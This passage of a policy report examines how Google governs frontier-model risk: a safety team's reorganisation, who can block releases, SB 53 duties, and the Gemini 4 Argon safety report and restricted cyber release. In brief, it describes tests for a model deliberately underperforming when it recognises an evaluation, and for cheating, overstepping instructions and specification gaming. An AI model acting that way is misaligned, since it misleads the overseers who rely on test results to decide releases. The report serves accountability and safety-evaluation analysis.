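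King replied that her team would keep its area of work, its access to Google DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount. She added that publishing research externally would remain important and have support. Google said that bringing together the teams working on safety and responsibility would give them more influence over models and products. Darth Sahara (2026) reports both replies in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian summary of an account by the news site Quartz.

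Google gave nearly the opposite reason for an earlier reorganisation. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two reorganisations did not necessarily involve the same people, and Google moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group around the same time. But Google treated closeness to the developers as an advantage for this kind of work at the time.

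Access matters because Google has to recheck its models as it retrains them. Testers who learn late about a training run, or who cannot use the latest checkpoint with the right software tools, may miss a dangerous ability. If Google keeps to King's assurance, the change of department does not have to make the tests worse.

The team's independence is harder to judge. It used to answer to Google DeepMind, which wants to release the models the team was testing. Moving testers out of the organisation that develops the models can give them more freedom to report bad news. But Global Affairs must persuade lawmakers that Google manages AI risks well, which could be harder if the team found that a model had reached a CCL or that a safeguard had failed. King's reported assurances cover resources and publication, but not whether an objection from her team can delay a release.

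The reorganisation did not require Google to change the Framework, because version 3.1 does not assign any task to a named team or executive. If it had assigned the CBRN tests to a team at Google DeepMind, moving that team might have been a material change, and SB 53 would then have required Google to publish the new text with a justification. The public instead learned of the move from a leaked email.

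### Who can block a release

Suppose testers conclude that a new model has reached the CBRN CCL and that its safeguards are too weak, but the head of the lab wants to release it. Outsiders can tell that the release needs approval from the Launch Review forum and that a governance function must accept the remaining risk, including the safety case. Google has therefore committed to a decision that could block the release.

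Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers have a vote in that decision, or whether Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can overrule a refusal. Google mentions escalation procedures but does not say who handles escalated cases. The board could presumably intervene, but the Framework does not give it a role in the decision. The Framework also does not describe a channel for employees who think Google has accepted too much risk, though Google may have one elsewhere. SB 53 protects some employees who report such dangers.

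Neither state law gives officials the power to judge a model's safety before its release. California's Attorney General could later sue if Google had failed to follow its Framework, and releasing a model at a CCL without anyone accepting the risk would be a clear breach. It would be much harder to show that the wrong people had accepted the risk, because Google has not published who is supposed to accept it.

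## Whether Google has followed the Framework

Outsiders cannot observe Google's decisions about its models, so they judge whether it follows the Framework mainly by the documents it publishes with each release. In 2025, before SB 53, Google's release of a leading model without those documents caused a dispute. The most detailed evidence on adherence to version 3.1 of the Framework is Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

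### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it promoted the model as its most capable. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2023, Google and other developers agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluation results. In Seoul, they promised to be open about how they assess severe risks, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

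On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 16 April, Google released a "preview", which PauseAI considers essentially the same model, with a six-page card. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers".

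Kevin Bankston, an AI policy adviser, criticised the card's "meager" information on safety evaluations, according to Fortune. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed technical report would follow. In the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google described its policy as one technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google dated that report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), 17 June, nearly three months after the first release.

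The delay in the full report was therefore deliberate. The critics had a stronger case about the missing model card, because people were already using the model even though Google called it experimental. But Google's promises were voluntary, and no authority could rule on whether they applied to experimental releases.

That argument is weaker under SB 53. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. If Google now offered the public a model for everyday work, calling it experimental would probably not by itself excuse Google from publishing a transparency report. Google could still publish the longer technical report later, as long as the model card contained what the law requires.

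### Models released since January 2026

Google had changed its practice before the law took effect. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, the same month as the model's card. The report applied version 3.0 of the Framework.

For 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, four new Flash models, two Flash-Lite models, Gemini 4 Argon, and several image, audio and robotics models. The list has no obvious gap like the one in spring 2025. However, it gives only one date for each card, which may be when Google published the card or when it last updated it. To prove that a card was late, an outsider would need a copy of the page from the day the model was released.

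SB 53 applies only to models above a computing threshold, which some of these models may not meet. The cards suggest that Google publishes them regularly, but the law may not have required every one.

Google has published full safety reports less often than model cards. Google DeepMind says that the reports contain the full results of its evaluations and that the cards summarise them. In July 2026, the only safety report listed on its Framework page was for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) had already described Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a card without a full report can comply, but it gives outside experts less evidence to examine.

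The pace of releases makes this more important. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes one based on 3.6. The 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards are dated about three weeks apart. Under version 3.1 of the Framework, Google may skip a full assessment if a new model has not changed enough since the last fully assessed checkpoint. This should catch small improvements that add up to a large one, but only if Google compares each new model with that checkpoint and not with the previous release. To check this, an outsider would need to know which checkpoint Google used for each model.

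### What Google assessed in Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the new tier of thresholds from version 3.1. Google assessed the model in all four of the Framework's domains, though the report uses the heading "loss of control" for the risks that the Framework groups as AI research and misalignment.

| Domain | Levels assessed | Other evidence | Separate section on external testing |
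|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CCL and TCL | Static evaluations; a check for deliberate underperformance; tests of safeguards | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | CCL | Elicitation; tests of safeguards | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL | Elicitation | Yes |
| Loss of control | CCL and TCL | Wider assessments of AI research, loss of control and alignment | None within the CCL and TCL assessments |

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions or software tools. Google's CBRN assessment included a check for deliberate underperformance because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. A falsely low score in that assessment could lead Google to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

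The sections on external testing clearly improve on the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google covers independent testers separately from its work with other third parties, and gives them their own section in each of the three misuse domains. The Framework commits Google to outside help only "as needed", so Google did more for Argon than the Framework strictly requires.

Google also tested how well its safeguards against misuse cover harmful requests about cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and how well they resist jailbreaks. Its account of these tests has no section on manipulation, although Google devoted more pages to assessing that CCL than to any other.

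The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. These findings imply that Argon had reached neither the acceleration CCL nor the automation CCL.

Google's examples of Argon at work fit the second finding. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Argon agents made changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres. Other agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, and the new code must pass audits and review before Google uses it. This is substantial engineering work, but it does not show how much faster Google now improves its AI models.

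The first finding is hard for outsiders to check. An independent laboratory can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but only Google has the records that show how quickly its research is progressing. The Framework also gives no figure for "substantial" acceleration, so even someone with those records could disagree with Google about the finding.

For loss of control more broadly, Google sets out the scope and key assumptions of its assessment. Publishing the assumptions is useful because critics can challenge the argument without access to the model. Google also looks at whether Argon cheats on tasks, oversteps its instructions, or satisfies the wording of a task while defeating its purpose (specification gaming).

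### The restricted release

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first withheld it from the public, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). The first outside users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said it would give them and its internal teams a version without cyber guardrails.

The reason for caution is that, according to Google, Argon can find, validate and patch critical software flaws without human help. In a test by the security company Wiz, the model probed live web systems without seeing their source code. Zorz reports that Argon beat Google's earlier 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the systems, finding flaws and producing evidence that the flaws were real. Attackers could use the same skills. But the cyber CCL depends on how much a model adds to expected harm, and comparing Argon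 with an older Google model does not measure that.

Giving only vetted defenders access to Argon is consistent with the Framework, which allows Google to verify users and consider how widely to release a model. Version 3.1 also requires Google to have either fully assessed Argon before the defenders received it or decided that giving them a model without cyber guardrails was low-risk. The date of the safety report does not show which of these Google did, because Google could have finished the tests well before it published the report.

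Google could remove the cyber guardrails for its own teams without a separate decision about misuse, because the Framework's rule on accepting misuse risks covers only external releases.

### Whether the documents were on time

By 30 September, Google had said publicly that it was still adjusting Argon's guardrails with feedback from early testers, and strengthening its defences against cyber and CBRN misuse before the broad release. It also said that internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested these safeguards, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

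The broad release came on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the same day. The model card's listed date is also 13 October, while the full safety report gives only the month. For the broad release, these dates are consistent with SB 53's deadline for transparency reports.

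It is less clear whether Google had already deployed Argon through the Fairwind Program. If Google gave defenders the model mainly so they could help evaluate it, the legal duty had not yet begun. Google's use of early testers' feedback supports that reading. But if Google mainly wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in real systems, the release looks more like deployment, even though few people had access.

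Wiz was already using Argon in its Scan for Good program, which finds dangerous weaknesses in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free. Google said the model had found a serious flaw in hospital software. This practical use does not settle the legal question, because Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025 and a company it owns may not count as a third party.

Even if the Fairwind release was a deployment, the known dates do not show a breach. Google may have had an earlier version of the card online on 30 September, since the list shows only the latest date. It may also have given the defenders access some time after the announcement. To decide whether Google was late, a regulator would need to know when the first outside user received Argon, what that access was for, and which documents were public at the time.

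### Complaints and outside judgements

As of early December 2026, no regulator or watchdog appears to have publicly accused Google of breaching SB 53. This is only weak evidence that Google has complied, because the law has been in effect for less than a year and only Google has access to many of the facts that would reveal a breach.

Public comparisons of developers have similar limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the tests that eight companies ran on their models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It recorded that Anthropic's final safety tests used the same model version that the company released. This detail is worth looking for in Google's reports too, because a model can gain abilities in the last stage of training. The institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticised the "weak teeth" of developers' frameworks.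 It judged companies' written rules as well as their conduct, so a poor result would not by itself mean that a company had broken its rules.

### Who can check

The public can check whether a report exists and whether it covers the Framework's domains. Outside specialists can check more if Google publishes enough detail about its methods, and independent testers can compare Google's results with their own. But none of them can confirm from a published report that the model's weights have the recommended security, or that the right people accepted the remaining risk.

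California's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not, including summaries of Google's internal-use assessments. These should be relevant to a model that Google's own teams use without cyber guardrails, but Google writes them, so they are not an independent audit. The state's public account of incidents will omit company names, so readers may not be able to tell whether any of the incidents involved Google.

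The Attorney General can test Google's account in court, where unredacted versions of its documents could become evidence. SB 53 bans misleading statements, so Google takes a legal risk if it describes an assessment it did not carry out, though not if it makes a reasonable mistake in good faith.

Google's employees are best placed to notice a skipped test or an ignored objection, and the law protects some of those who report one. Outsiders could answer most of the questions that the Argon release leaves open if Google published its yearly review of its adherence to the Framework, along with a list of the models it had fully assessed and the dates of their first external use.
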